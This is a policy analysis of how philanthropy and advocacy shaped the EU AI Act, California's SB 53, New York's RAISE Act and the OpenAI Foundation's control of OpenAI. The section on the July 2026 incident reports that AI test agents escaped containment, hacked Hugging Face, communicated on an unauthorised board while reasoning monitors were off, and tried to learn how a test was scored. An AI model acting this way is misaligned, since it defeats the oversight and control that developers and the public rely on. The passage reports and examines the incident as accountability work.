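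The European AI & Society Fund's *Annual report 2023* (2024) credits grantees with helping to secure two protections that it calls "potentially significant". One is the fundamental rights impact assessment, in which some organisations must examine how a high-risk AI system could affect people's rights before using it. The other lets people seek redress if an AI system discriminates against them.

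Academic research supports part of this account. In *The AI Act Roller Coaster*, Palmiotto (2024) used process tracing, following the law through its drafts and negotiations to see who changed what. She found that Parliament succeeded in strengthening rights protections in the final negotiations. However, national governments had the most influence on policing, migration and national security because they were reluctant to give the EU authority over these subjects.

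The grantees therefore claimed successes in the institution that did most to strengthen the Act. This mildly supports their account, but Parliament may already have cared about rights and needed no persuading. An evaluator could learn more by comparing the grantees' proposals with Parliament's amendments, checking which came first, and interviewing opponents as well as allies.

The groups also faced strong competition from corporate lobbyists. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports that 78% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests. It argues that the French start-up Mistral AI and the German start-up Aleph Alpha did most to weaken the rules for general-purpose models, by winning over their national governments. If so, campaigners suffered a setback on the part of the Act that matters most for frontier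 companies.

Campaigners themselves found fault with the final Act. AlgorithmWatch's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* compares the text with the demands that rights groups had made together over three years. Groups usually have reason to exaggerate their success, so this criticism makes their narrower claims a little more believable.

Funders may also have affected which dangers legislators heard about. Fenner's *Between Fundamental Rights and Existential Risks* analysed policy and campaign documents and found a split between older digital rights groups and newer groups concerned with existential risk. It argues that the split was partly due to differences in the groups' finances. That would be an effect of philanthropy, though one that would be hard to find in the text of the Act.

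### What the groups saved and lost in 2026

In November 2025, before much of the AI Act applied, the European Commission proposed amending it as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to Amnesty International's *Safeguard the AI Act*, more than 133 organisations and experts had asked the Commission not to reopen the Act.

The European AI & Society Fund's *Standing up for safeguards* (2026) describes how groups responded by analysing 300 pages of technical proposals. The fund commissioned legal analysis of the Act to help them plan. The groups also joined labour and environmental campaigners who faced similar cuts to their own protections, and 470 organisations signed a common demand.

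They failed to stop the most important change, a delay to the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, just before most of those duties were due to begin. Stand-alone systems, such as those employers use in hiring, now have until 2 December 2027, and systems built into products have until August 2028. ECNL, a European legal group, warns in *AI Omnibus* (2026) that companies may rush systems to market before the deadline, because the rules won't apply to older systems unless someone substantially modifies them.

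The groups had more success with a public register. A company whose system is in a high-risk category can exempt itself by deciding that the system poses no significant threat, but it has to register that decision. The Commission wanted to drop the registration requirement. ECNL credits civil society with stopping this. The final law keeps the register, but companies no longer have to publish their reasons or name the countries where people use the system. The law also keeps the rights impact assessments, which some industry groups wanted to abolish.

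ECNL's claim of credit is plausible but hard to confirm. Both Parliament and the national governments found complete removal of the requirement unacceptable, perhaps because legislators had added it only two years earlier. But the European AI & Society Fund describes the current Parliament as dominated by right-wing parties focused on competitiveness and deregulation, which makes Parliament's resistance more surprising and strengthens the case that the campaign mattered.

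Defeats can also have competing explanations. Campaigners blame the delay on industry lobbying and the EU's drive for competitiveness. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the more practical reason that legislators wanted companies to have the necessary technical standards before the duties began. Those standards were still unfinished, and more money for campaigners would hardly have completed them sooner.

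When negotiators agreed on the final text of the AI Omnibus in May 2026, Amnesty International, EDRi and seven other groups asked Parliament and the governments to reject it (Amnesty International, *AI Omnibus deal lawmakers should reject a rollback of AI safeguards*), but both approved it.

The rights impact assessments apply to high-risk systems, so most organisations probably won't have to carry one out until December 2027. Until then, one of the main achievements the European AI & Society Fund credits to its grantees will have little practical effect. The fund's €120,000 grant to EDRi is partly for monitoring how countries enforce the Act and for bringing complaints and lawsuits. Whether the earlier grants were worthwhile may depend on that work.

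### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

In California, outside groups can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means they help draft it and organise support. SB 1047, written by Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Wiener's office lists the bill's sponsors as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth-led group now called Encode. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

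A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. According to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, from Wiener's office, the bill requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report the most serious incidents. It also protects whistleblowers and sets up a public computing cluster. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored this bill too, along with a newer group, the Secure AI Project.

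Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) calls the law the end of a multi-year campaign that Wiener and the three sponsors had led. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill confirms that they were its sponsors, so this claim has better documentation than most. But other people had a strong influence on the law too:

- Newsom set up a working group of AI experts after his veto, and Economic Security Project (2025), an affiliate of one of the sponsors, says that SB 53 follows its recommendations.
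- Anthropic supported the bill. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a statement by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that it played "a key role" and argued for a stronger version.
- Newsom wanted a law that the industry could live with. California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presents it as a boost to innovation as well as a protection for the public.

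These explanations overlap. Newsom appointed the experts because he had vetoed SB 1047, which two of the same groups had sponsored. Their failed bill may therefore have contributed more to SB 53 than anything they did in 2025.

The sponsors also had to accept a weaker law. Amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and let companies keep risk assessments of models for internal use private, provided they send confidential summaries to the state's emergency office. The last change matters because companies may use their most capable models internally before releasing them.

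Connecting SB 53 to particular funders is much harder. Encode doesn't accept money from corporations, and it names several of its funders, including the Heising-Simons Foundation, the Future of Life Institute, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund, which combines money from several donors. But its list doesn't show who paid for the work on SB 53, and the Secure AI Project doesn't disclose its donors.

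Limits on lobbying are one reason it is hard to link foundation grants to the passage of SB 53. If a private foundation showed that its grant had paid for the campaign to pass the bill, it might also show that it had broken the law. As a result, the evidence that any one funder contributed is weak, although the evidence that the bill's sponsors did is fairly good.

### New York's RAISE Act and federal pre-emption

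Encode also campaigned for New York's RAISE Act, which, like SB 53, deals with severe risks from advanced models. In a public reply to critics, Encode said the bill exempted small start-ups. It covered only risks that could cause more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 100 deaths or injuries, in a single incident.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53. California's example may have influenced the act more than anything campaigners did in New York. Encode helped to create that example, so its funders could still deserve some credit, but that claim depends on two uncertain links: Encode's influence on SB 53 and SB 53's influence on the New York act. A rebuttal on a website is an output, and there is little public evidence that it changed a legislator's mind.

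Congress could pre-empt both laws with a federal one. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Safety groups had opposed the moratorium, but so had many Republican governors and a bipartisan group of state attorneys general. The margin was so large that the vote would probably have gone the same way even if one of these groups had not campaigned.

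Later efforts to protect state laws have had far more money, but not all of it is philanthropic. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that $20 million of this advocacy group's funds came from Anthropic. But Anthropic has not consistently defended state laws. Mowshowitz describes a leaked federal bill that the company drafted and shared with Congress, which would have pre-empted significant parts of them. He thought passing it wasn't clearly better than passing nothing.

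Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, publicly criticised the draft in a longer list of complaints about Anthropic. Amodei replied at length and, by Mowshowitz's account, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. Few small nonprofits get a detailed answer from the head of a company worth more than a trillion dollars. But Amodei didn't promise to withdraw the proposal, and the argument over pre-emption was still going on in late October 2026.

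### The investigation of OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both nonprofits, investigated how the agents had behaved. Coefficient Giving's grant to Redwood helped to maintain an organisation that had the right expertise, could start work at short notice and didn't need OpenAI's money. Stan says the grant "bought the investigation", which is true only in this indirect sense, because the three researchers spent just six days at OpenAI.

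Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, set out the terms of their work. They took no payment, although OpenAI let them use about $400,000 of its computing services free to analyse the data. They reviewed about 1,300 records of agents' activity and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. But OpenAI kept a good deal of control:

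- It defined the period that the investigation covered and added one of the seven questions.
- It could remove non-public information from the published findings, though the investigators could always describe the scope and terms of their work.
- The effectiveness of its safeguards, the extent of the security breach and its plans to prevent another one were outside the scope.
- The investigators couldn't run the main model involved. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.

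They also had so much data that they had to rely on one of OpenAI's models for much of the analysis, and they warn that it made mistakes and may have described the agents too charitably.

The investigation still gave the public a better account of what had happened. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI first reported that the agents had wanted to steal the answers to a test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed more interested in learning how the test was scored. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the outside assessment informed the company's own analysis. This confirmation from the company under investigation is useful, though OpenAI benefits from appearing open to scrutiny.

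Even without philanthropy, OpenAI would probably have sought some outside review, since it also had the commercial security company CrowdStrike check key findings. A paid contractor seems less likely to have published a long account of the agents' reasoning, including a list of what OpenAI had kept out of scope.

METR may also have influenced the terms. It had called for AI companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious, or at least review the companies' work. Six of the seven questions closely resemble ones METR had already proposed publicly. However, the agreement left out other topics from METR's proposal, such as whether the incident was part of a wider pattern and how training had produced the behaviour.

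Some readers thought the terms were too restrictive. One commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for demanding them and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, by law if necessary. Wijk and colleagues call the exercise an excellent precedent. But OpenAI allowed the investigation voluntarily, and the precedent doesn't oblige any company to allow another.

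News coverage spread the findings and kept some pressure on OpenAI. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) also covered what the company still hadn't disclosed. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported researchers' warning that better security controls alone wouldn't prevent similar incidents. Neither article shows that OpenAI changed its conduct because of the investigation, and any such change would be hard to separate from the effects of the break-in itself.

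### Do funded networks have too much influence?

Critics of AI safety groups often credit philanthropy with more influence than the evidence supports. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* connects AI bills in Republican states to a network around Dustin Moskovitz, a major Democratic donor. Nick Beckstead, who leads the Secure AI Project, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and the project's policy director also used to work there.

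The Washington Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy* reports that the Secure AI Project helped Encode commission polling that favoured HB 286, a Utah bill, and hired a former Republican speaker of the Utah House as its lobbyist. The project's co-founder and one of its policy analysts also registered as lobbyists in the state.

Encode replied that it is nonpartisan and works with policymakers from both parties. The Secure AI Project said it was proud to support Republican and Democratic legislators who want to protect children and the public from severe harm. These replies answer the charge of party bias better than the charge of hidden money. Encode publishes a list of its funders, but the Secure AI Project keeps its donors secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the suspicions about those donors are fair.

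Polling and hired lobbyists are ordinary, legal tactics, and AI companies use them too. A former job at Open Philanthropy suggests that someone shares its outlook, but not that they take its instructions. To show that a network changed the law, critics would need evidence that legislators would have acted differently without it. Funders who tell their donors they changed the law need the same evidence, which they mostly don't have, and they can hardly object when opponents repeat the claim as an accusation.

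Concentrated funding can be a problem even if no donor dictates a policy. A few funders can determine which groups survive, and so which proposals reach legislators backed by good research and a professional campaign. Reducing philanthropy wouldn't necessarily make the debate fairer. In Brussels, where companies already had most of the senior meetings on AI, officials might then hear even less from anyone else. Publishing donors' names and the size of their gifts would address more of the problem than cutting funding would.

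### The cases ranked by strength of evidence

The table starts with the best-supported case. It lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund under single large donors because Jaan Tallinn has supplied most of its money.

| Case | Result | Pooled funds | Single large donors | Evidence that philanthropy contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Investigation of OpenAI's agents, 2026** | A public account of the agents' behaviour, but no right to investigate the next incident | None known | Coefficient Giving, through Redwood | Strong for the published account; weak for any change in OpenAI's conduct |
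| **EU AI Act, 2024** | Rights impact assessments and a route to redress; weaker protections on policing and migration | European AI & Society Fund | Unclear | Moderate: research confirms Parliament's role, but the grantees' influence on Parliament is mostly self-reported |
| **California's SB 1047 and SB 53, 2024–2025** | A veto, then a law with weaker penalties than its sponsors first proposed | Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund, through Encode | Survival and Flourishing Fund, through Encode; the Secure AI Project's donors are unknown | Moderate for the sponsors; weak for any one funder |
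| **Changes to the EU AI Act, 2026** | Public register and impact assessments kept, but the main duties delayed | European AI & Society Fund | Unclear | Weak to moderate: Parliament and governments may have kept them anyway |
| **New York's RAISE Act, 2025** | A law brought closer to SB 53 | The same fund as for SB 53, through Encode | The same fund as for SB 53, through Encode | Weak: little beyond Encode's public advocacy |
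| **Federal pre-emption, 2025–2026** | Moratorium defeated in 2025; new proposals still under debate in October 2026 | None known | Unclear; Anthropic, a company, gave $20 million to Public First Action | Weak: the 2025 vote was nearly unanimous and had many other supporters |

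## Does the OpenAI Foundation's stake shape what OpenAI does?

The OpenAI Foundation can replace OpenAI's directors and stop the company from releasing a model. According to court testimony, its safety committee has formally asked for a delay twice. Those requests are the best evidence so far that the Foundation affects the company's decisions. In the other well-known cases, the nonprofit's board either lost a dispute with the company's staff and investors or acted under outside pressure. The value of the Foundation's shares mattered little in these cases, because its control comes from a separate class of stock.

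### Shares and control

In October 2025, OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. After the restructuring, the Foundation held ordinary shares, rights to more, and a special class of stock called Class N. OpenAI's *Our structure* and the company's agreement with California describe what each holding does.

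| Holding | What it gives the Foundation | If the Foundation gave it up |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary shares**, about 26% of the company in October 2025 | A share of the company's value, which it can sell to pay for grants | It would keep control of the board |
| **A warrant**, or right to more shares | Extra shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years | It would keep control of the board |
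| **Class N stock** | Power to appoint and remove the company's directors, and to block certain changes | It would keep its wealth but lose control |

Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, point out that the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still control the board. The memorandum OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) supports this, since it makes control depend only on the Class N stock. Fortune (2026) was therefore wrong to write that the nonprofit "ceded 74% control" when it kept a 26% stake. Microsoft ended up with a slightly larger stake, about 27%, but cannot appoint directors.

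Only the Foundation can appoint directors, but Not For Private Gain, a campaign by AI safety and legal groups, notes that the Foundation's right to remove them isn't exclusive. Someone else, presumably the shareholders, could dismiss a director the Foundation wanted to keep, though the Foundation would still choose the replacement.

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, according to Inside Philanthropy. A listing wouldn't end the Foundation's control by itself, because the company needs the Foundation's written approval to create any other stock that votes on directors. But the Foundation's board could give that approval or part with the Class N stock. It would have to tell California's attorney general at least 21 days before agreeing to a change of control. The memorandum gives the attorney general no veto at that point, though he could go to court.

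### What California and Delaware obtained

State attorneys general supervise charities' assets on the public's behalf, so OpenAI needed those of California, where it is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, not to object to its plan. Not For Private Gain (2026) counts 20 concessions that the two attorneys general secured. The most important one requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most work at least as well as people) benefits all of humanity.

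The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee is meant to enforce this. It can demand more precautions or halt a new model's release even if the company has tested the model and concluded that it meets OpenAI's own safety standards. The memorandum calls for a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the committee this right of approval. If the company ignored the committee, the Foundation could presumably sue over the contract or replace the company's directors.

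Not For Private Gain checked OpenAI's compliance with each term in September 2026. The table gives the main results, updated for one later appointment.

| Term | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors | In force |
| The safety committee can halt a release | In force, with two formal requests for a delay |
| A second director sits only on the Foundation's board within a year | Met in September 2026 |
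| The company gives the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge | Unclear, with no public sign of any staff for overseeing the company |
| Most of the company's directors are independent | Met on a narrow definition, which critics dispute |
| The company publishes a yearly report on its mission | First report due around the end of October 2026 |

OpenAI hasn't said publicly what counts as a "safety and security" decision. The term obviously covers halting a model that could help build weapons, but it's less clear whether it covers the company's contract with the Pentagon, or a choice to train models in a way that makes their reasoning harder to monitor. The committee can block fewer decisions if the company reads the term narrowly.

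Fan and Nguyen, writing in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, argue that corporate law should require every AI start-up to have a board-level safety committee. Unlike an ordinary committee, OpenAI's belongs to the Foundation, so the company can't simply abolish it. But its independence still depends on who sits on the Foundation's board.

### Nine directors with two jobs

In autumn 2026, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sat on the company's board. The other two were Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September. Both can attend the company's board meetings but cannot vote.

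Replacing the company's board would take six of the 11 votes on the Foundation's board, and at least four of those would have to come from the nine directors who sit on both boards. The power to appoint directors is therefore a weak check on the company in ordinary disagreements, though it might matter if the directors fell out with the chief executive, Sam Altman, who is one of the nine.

Christiano's appointment met the requirement for a second Foundation-only director about six weeks before the deadline. OpenAI had earlier said that an existing director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board, but it added a newcomer instead, so nobody had to give up a seat on the company's board. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported that two months before Christiano's appointment, OpenAI had added two bank executives, David Vélez of Nubank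 and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards. The number of directors on both boards therefore rose from seven to nine during the year.

OpenAI defends the overlap between the two boards as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". The argument has some merit, because directors who attend the company's meetings know more about its plans than outsiders would, and an isolated board can easily misjudge how much support it has. But in the 1990s, California let nonprofit health insurers become businesses only after their charitable assets were safe, and the deals created foundations with their own boards. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation made this comparison in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). The same article mentions Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls a drug company but has a fully independent board.

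Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Vélez and Vince both run companies that buy enough from OpenAI for it to profile them on its website. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the restructuring, lists other ties that came to light in court. For example, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras while Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, owned shares in it. The board's chair, Bret Taylor, runs Sierra, an AI company that partners with OpenAI. These ties mean that even directors who aren't OpenAI employees may gain when it grows, though they don't show that anyone voted improperly.

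### What would count as influence

The best evidence of the Foundation's influence would be a record of it requiring something other than what the company wanted, and the company complying. A new safety policy is weaker evidence, because OpenAI might have adopted it anyway to satisfy customers, regulators or its own researchers. A decision by the Foundation's board that matches what the company wanted doesn't show whether the Foundation has influence.

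It also matters whether the Foundation's shares or its legal powers caused a given outcome. If the safety committee delays a model, the cause is the Foundation's legal powers, and its $167 billion in shares and share rights may be irrelevant. The nonprofit had most of these powers before it owned ordinary shares. The committee got its present authority in September 2024, more than a year before the restructuring.

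### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The nonprofit used its power most boldly before it had any ordinary shares. On 17 November 2023 its board dismissed Altman, saying he hadn't been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days. Of the four directors who had removed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

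The board had the legal right to dismiss its chief executive, but it couldn't make the staff work for someone else, and without them there would have been little left to control. Many employees also stood to make money from a planned sale of their shares, which the dismissal had put in doubt. The board hurt its case by explaining so little, and a better-prepared board might have won. Still, the episode shows that formal control can fail when employees and investors unite against it.

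The Foundation's 26% stake can't stop staff from leaving for other jobs, and more shares wouldn't have solved that problem. A narrower power, such as delaying one model by a month, may be more useful in practice because it gives staff less reason to revolt.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

After the crisis, OpenAI explored structures that would have weakened or ended the nonprofit's control. The plan it announced in December 2024 would have left the nonprofit with shares in the business but no control over it. California then confirmed that it was investigating, and former employees asked the attorneys general to block the plan, according to Charity Navigator, which rates US charities. In May 2025, OpenAI abandoned the part of the plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control.

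Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of labour groups, civil rights organisations, other nonprofits and some foundations, also campaigned against the change. It had more than 60 members by January 2026, and its leaders include Orson Aguilar of LatinoProsperity and Catherine Bracy of TechEquity. Not For Private Gain campaigned separately and put more emphasis on AI safety and the legal terms.

Philanthropy paid for at least some of this work. The Omidyar Network helped petition California's attorney general, and the San Francisco Foundation belonged to the coalition. Encode, whose staff helped write Not For Private Gain's analyses, receives money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Heising-Simons Foundation and others. Neither campaign seems to have a public budget, so the largest funder and the total cost are unknown.

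The campaigns probably strengthened the attorneys general's position, but the officials had the legal power to act and might have used it without them. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (October 2025), California Attorney General Rob Bonta said his office had investigated OpenAI's plans for a year and a half and won concessions through "extensive negotiations". That would put the start of the investigation in about spring 2024. An evaluator would want to know whether the first petitions came before or after that, and which of the final terms the campaigners had asked for. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival, was also suing to stop the restructuring.

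There is better evidence that outside pressure improved the details. OpenAI's revised plan of May 2025 kept nonprofit control in principle but left a lot undecided. Not For Private Gain warned that the plan wouldn't, by default, create an enforceable duty to put the mission first. It also cited reports that OpenAI hadn't decided whether the nonprofit could remove the company's directors. The final agreement settled both points in the nonprofit's favour, although the duty to consider only the mission covers just safety and security.

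In this case, outsiders defended the nonprofit's control against a plan its own board had proposed. The outcome is better evidence about the strength of charity law than about the board. If OpenAI had been an ordinary company from the start, campaigners would have had no charitable assets to defend, and the attorneys general would have had far less leverage.

Whether the Foundation's 26% stake was fair payment for what the nonprofit gave up remains in dispute. Aguilar and Bracy say that no independent appraiser confirmed it was, and that a court could still order OpenAI to hand over more shares. OpenAI says independent financial advisers advised the Foundation's board. According to the California memorandum, Bonta relied on information from OpenAI, including on whether the deal was fair to the nonprofit.

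### Delayed releases

In May 2026, Kolter testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". The committee had also caused delays by asking for more data before its final review. He said nobody at the company had pushed back.

Kolter's account in court is direct evidence that the committee affects what OpenAI does, but it doesn't establish which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what changed in the meantime. The lack of resistance could mean that the company respects the committee, that the delays were too short to matter much, or that OpenAI's own safety staff also wanted more time.

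Outsiders can't settle these questions because the key documents are private. They include:

- the contract that gives the committee its right of approval
- the board resolution of September 2024 that defines its authority
- the agreement on staff and resources for the Foundation
- any record of the committee's decisions and the company's responses

Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish the resolution and the relevant parts of the contract, and to explain in its yearly report when the committee has used its powers. A list of dates and outcomes would answer the main question, and OpenAI could leave out technical details that might help attackers.

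OpenAI has also slowed down without crediting the committee. In August 2026 it said in *Pacing our model development* that it was slowing some of its most advanced training runs to speed up work on safeguards. The slowdown followed the break-in at Hugging Face and a preliminary finding that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. Managers had plenty of their own reasons to slow down, so the decision is weak evidence of the Foundation's influence.

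OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and released Astra around the start of September. Its Preparedness Framework, which governs such releases, was supposed to set out safeguards for a model with critical abilities before OpenAI built one. OpenAI had promised to update the framework but hadn't finished when it classified Astra as critical. According to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), the safety committee has the final say on releases, so it presumably approved Astra. The committee may have had good evidence that the new safeguards were adequate, but the public hasn't seen its reasons.

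### The Foundation and the July 2026 incident

The break-in at Hugging Face was the first big test of the new structure. OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop it. Agents were exchanging messages on an unauthorised board by 12 May. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the hacking test but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company resumed testing three days later. OpenAI has acknowledged that its systems for monitoring models' reasoning weren't running on these tests.

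It isn't known whether anyone told the safety committee about the earlier warning signs. It would be a failure of reporting if nobody did, and a failure of judgement if the committee knew and let the tests continue. Either way, the committee's best-known power, which is over releases, would have been of limited use because the agents did the damage during internal testing. Its wider authority over safety practices does cover testing, but a part-time committee can use that authority only if someone keeps it informed.

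Staffing is an obvious weakness. Not For Private Gain found no public sign in September that the Foundation employed anyone to oversee the company, though it had hired several people to run its grants. The Foundation also had no chief executive. When a lawyer asked Taylor at the Musk trial whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research, he replied that the company "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". His answer was partly fair, because the nonprofit can oversee research without employing researchers. But he left out the oversight that OpenAI had promised two attorneys general, which is surprising because he chairs both boards.

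OpenAI said that the committee would oversee its investigation of the incident. Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents by early September. The Foundation's most visible response was to appoint Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and now also advises the US government on AI testing. The Foundation said its governance is stronger with people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions, and Christiano fits that description. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor the industry was on track to make that risk acceptable.

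It's hard to say whether one board member like Christiano can change much. He brings technical knowledge that most part-time directors lack, and OpenAI would lose public trust if he resigned in protest. But his appointment also improved the company's image at a bad moment. On a forum version of his announcement, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, a commenter with past ties to OpenAI argued that ties to the company had led safety researchers, himself included, to behave with less integrity. Christiano asks people to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify, which seems sensible.

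### What the lawsuits have done

California responded to the July incident itself rather than leaving it to the Foundation. Bonta's office was investigating by early September, and the state sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the company endangered the public and that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A year earlier, the state had helped to preserve a safety committee with the power to halt models. The lawsuit suggests that the state didn't think the committee was enough, though a state might well enforce its laws even against a company with excellent internal oversight.

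Penalties in the suit would reduce the value of the Foundation's shares, which gives it a financial reason to want OpenAI to win. But its charitable duty gives it a reason to welcome stronger safeguards, even if a court imposes them. How the Foundation's directors handle this conflict, and whether they take legal advice separately from the company, would be better evidence of independence than any appointment.

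Musk's lawsuit sought $134 billion and challenged the restructuring. As of October 2026, it hadn't undone the restructuring, and the Foundation still controlled the company. The lawsuit added to public knowledge of the Foundation mainly through the trial, which produced Kolter's testimony, Taylor's description of the nonprofit and details of directors' outside investments.

The case also led OpenAI to subpoena internal records from several of its nonprofit critics, including the San Francisco Foundation, to look for links to Musk. Robert Ross, who had served on the commission that advised OpenAI on its charitable work, called the subpoenas "distressing". The OpenAI Foundation did not publicly object to them.

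### How much the Foundation gives away

The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended it with $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes these figures from a New York Times report on the Foundation's tax filing. Those holdings put the Foundation ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation. Not For Private Gain put the stake at close to $200 billion by September 2026.

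The OpenAI Foundation's grants grew from $7.6 million in 2024, according to OpenAI's tax return, to about $41 million in 2025, or 0.025% of the foundation's year-end assets. Almost all of the 2025 total was a single round of $40.5 million for 208 US nonprofits, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation, called the amount embarrassingly small given OpenAI's resources.

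In March 2026 OpenAI said the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reported that by early December the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. The Foundation is therefore keeping to its plan, at least in what it has committed.

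Less is known about how the Foundation has divided the billion. Community grants are the easiest part to trace, with $9.5 million in June and $50 million in October, about 6% of the total. Most of the rest is presumably for the three other areas. The Foundation's September announcements covered public health data, AI forecasting for small farmers and voice technology. AI resilience, the area closest to oversight of AI companies, focuses on practical technical solutions. Fortune noted that Wojciech Zaremba, whom the Foundation chose to lead that area, was one of the few OpenAI co-founders still at the company.

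Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, announced a much larger pledge of an initial $25 billion for curing diseases and AI resilience, with no deadline. At $1 billion a year, the Foundation would take more than 25 years to fulfill it, because some of its current grants are for jobs and community groups, which the pledge doesn't cover. Not For Private Gain finds this pace odd, since Altman expects OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If the Foundation shares that view, it should want to spend most of its money soon.

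But a careful new funder has reasons to go slowly. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and much bigger grantmakers complain of too few staff. The Foundation also can't easily turn a large holding into cash before OpenAI lists on a stock market.

Critics also worry that the Foundation will pay for things the company should fund. In June it became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appear to have contributed company money. If OpenAI would otherwise have made the contribution, the Foundation's money partly benefited OpenAI's other shareholders. OpenAI's proposal that AI companies each give the US government 5% of their equity raises a similar question. If OpenAI took its 5% from the Foundation's holding, other investors would lose nothing, and the Foundation's response would be good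 evidence of whose interests its directors serve.

### Funding the mission or rewarding growth

Taylor argues that OpenAI's success helps the charity, because the Foundation's shares, which pay for its philanthropy, gain value as the company does. This is true but incomplete. Few charities could ever raise enough in donations to match the Foundation's $25 billion pledge, which it can offer only because OpenAI grew so fast.

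The same arrangement makes caution expensive for the Foundation. Suppose delaying a powerful model for three months would reduce OpenAI's value by 1%. On the end-of-2025 figures, the Foundation's ordinary shares would lose $1.4 billion in value, about 34 times what it gave away that year. A director who cares about medical research might honestly conclude that the delay would lead to deaths. The warrant adds to this pressure because it pays out only after extreme growth. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion at the restructuring, so a tenfold rise in the share price would value it at roughly $5 trillion, before counting any new shares.

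The agreement with the attorneys general is meant to prevent this kind of reasoning. When directors decide on safety, they are not allowed to consider shareholders' financial interests, including the Foundation's. But they must consider the mission, and a director could argue that more money for curing diseases serves it. A strict reading would exclude that argument, because accepting it would let nearly any profitable decision count as good for humanity. No court seems to have ruled on the question.

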